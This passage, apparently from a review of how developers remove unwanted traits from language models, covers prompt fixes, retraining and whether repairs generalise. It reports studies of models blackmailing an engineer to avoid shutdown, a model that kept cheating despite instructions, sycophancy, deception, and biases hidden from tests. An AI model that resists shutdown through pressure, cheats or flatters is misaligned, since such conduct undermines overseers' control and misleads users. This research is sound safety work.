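The experiments also suit the assumptions unusually well. The same system prompt produced the trait in all ten tasks, so the trait probably appears consistently. Egan and colleagues tested only one model, and only with LoRA, so the method may work differently when training changes all the weights. They also did not test traits that depend on the situation, such as the goblins that appeared mainly under the Nerdy prompt. STIFLE could also mix a hidden trait with the skills that developers want to transfer, for example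 if the tasks that teach the most skill also teach the most flattery. Egan and colleagues consider such a link unlikely, but a bias often accompanies quality.

### Instructions at the point of use

A developer can change the system prompt within minutes, as OpenAI did to reduce GPT-4o's flattery and to stop Codex from mentioning goblins. An instruction in the prompt has to describe the behaviour, and it affects only conversations that include it. The model may also fail to follow it. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained to cheat kept cheating when the prompt forbade it.

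Changing a prompt's wording can also hide a bias unintentionally. Egan and colleagues trained some student models on step-by-step reasoning from a teacher model with a favourite animal. When asked for their own favourite in one word, the students seldom named the teacher's. They named it more often when the prompt also included an instruction to reason first, as in their training examples. A developer who tests a repaired model with only one form of prompt may therefore conclude that the bias is gone when it has only become harder to trigger.

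### Whether repairs carry over to new situations

More training is the most common remedy, and developers need to know whether it changes the model generally or only in situations like the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Anthropic's Claude models. The main test put a model in fictional situations that tempted it to misbehave, including one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

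Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations similar to those in the test, in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. They then generated better responses by adding instructions about ethics and honesty to the prompts, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses explained why the assistant acted as it did.

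In another dataset, the user faced the difficult situation instead, and the assistant only gave advice, for instance to someone who could reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight.

| Training data | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with reasons | 30 | about 3% |
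| Similar situations, good behaviour with reasons | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users in difficult situations | 3 | about 1% |

Training on situations similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of conduct, where the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes the test less useful for detecting problems that remain elsewhere. They saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not.

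The advice data differed from the other data in more than its subject, because Claude had checked every advice response against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act) and then rewritten it. Without this last step, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%, nearly as high as with no training. Broader data was therefore not enough by itself, and better responses may also explain part of the advantage in the audit.

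Some training improved models' behavior even though it contained no conversations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, models with this training kept their advantage through a later round of reinforcement learning, which matters because most models go through several more stages after a repair. But the change was uneven. Trained models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name.

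These results apply only indirectly to amplified biases. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so when it had tools to use in unfamiliar situations, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. The remedy therefore had to supply missing training, whereas removing flattery means undoing something that training rewarded. They also think that training on the cases themselves is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular trick. A habit of mentioning goblins might well be narrow enough for that approach.

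More recent work gives stronger evidence that repairs can carry over, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, Claude read the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and tried to improve the scores on several public tests at once. In the privacy example in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked with three tests.

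The best methods substantially reduced all ten faults and largely preserved the models' general ability. They also worked on a test that Claude had not used during the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, did not find methods as good. Claude had to improve scores on several tests at once, which probably helped, because a method that exploits an oddity of one test is unlikely to raise scores on the others.

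Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about training that aims to shape a model's character as a whole, reporting that Anthropic's efforts often change Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team now puts more of its work into tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating what training will do. This is compatible with what Chen and colleagues showed, that a repair for sycophancy can also reduce it in new tests and conversations. Such a repair may still not improve other kinds of behaviour, or remove a form of sycophancy that none of the tests covers.

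### Repair or retraining

A developer can correct the data and train again instead of repairing the finished model. Retraining from the beginning is rarely practical because pretraining uses so much data. Olmo 3 used 5.9 trillion tokens in the main part of its pretraining, about two million times the 3 million tokens of advice data that worked for Claude. But a developer with saved checkpoints can often repeat only the stage that caused the problem, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2's DPO stage, using corrected data.

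Retraining has a clear advantage when the developer knows the cause, because the developer can also use the corrected data and reward to train later models. A repair to the weights or the prompt helps only the model that receives it. For example, OpenAI's instruction to Codex did not correct the data that could lead the next model to develop the goblin habit.

If the developer doesn't know the cause, retraining can repeat the bias or add a new one. Replacing Olmo 3's preference pairs with pairs from two other teachers would remove the contrast that made the model more sycophantic but introduce a new contrast. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, pairs from two almost equally sycophantic teachers still made the student more sycophantic, and swapping the labels of the original pairs made the student much less accurate. A new training run can also change other behaviours by chance, so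 the developer has to repeat all the old tests as well as the one for the known bias.

Today, another model often writes the corrected data. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write their advice data because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. This was a sensible precaution against a fault they could measure. But they then used the data to train Sonnet 4 itself, and hidden traits pass most easily from teacher to student when the two models share a starting point. If Sonnet 4 had another bias that nobody had tested for, the corrected data could have reinforced it.
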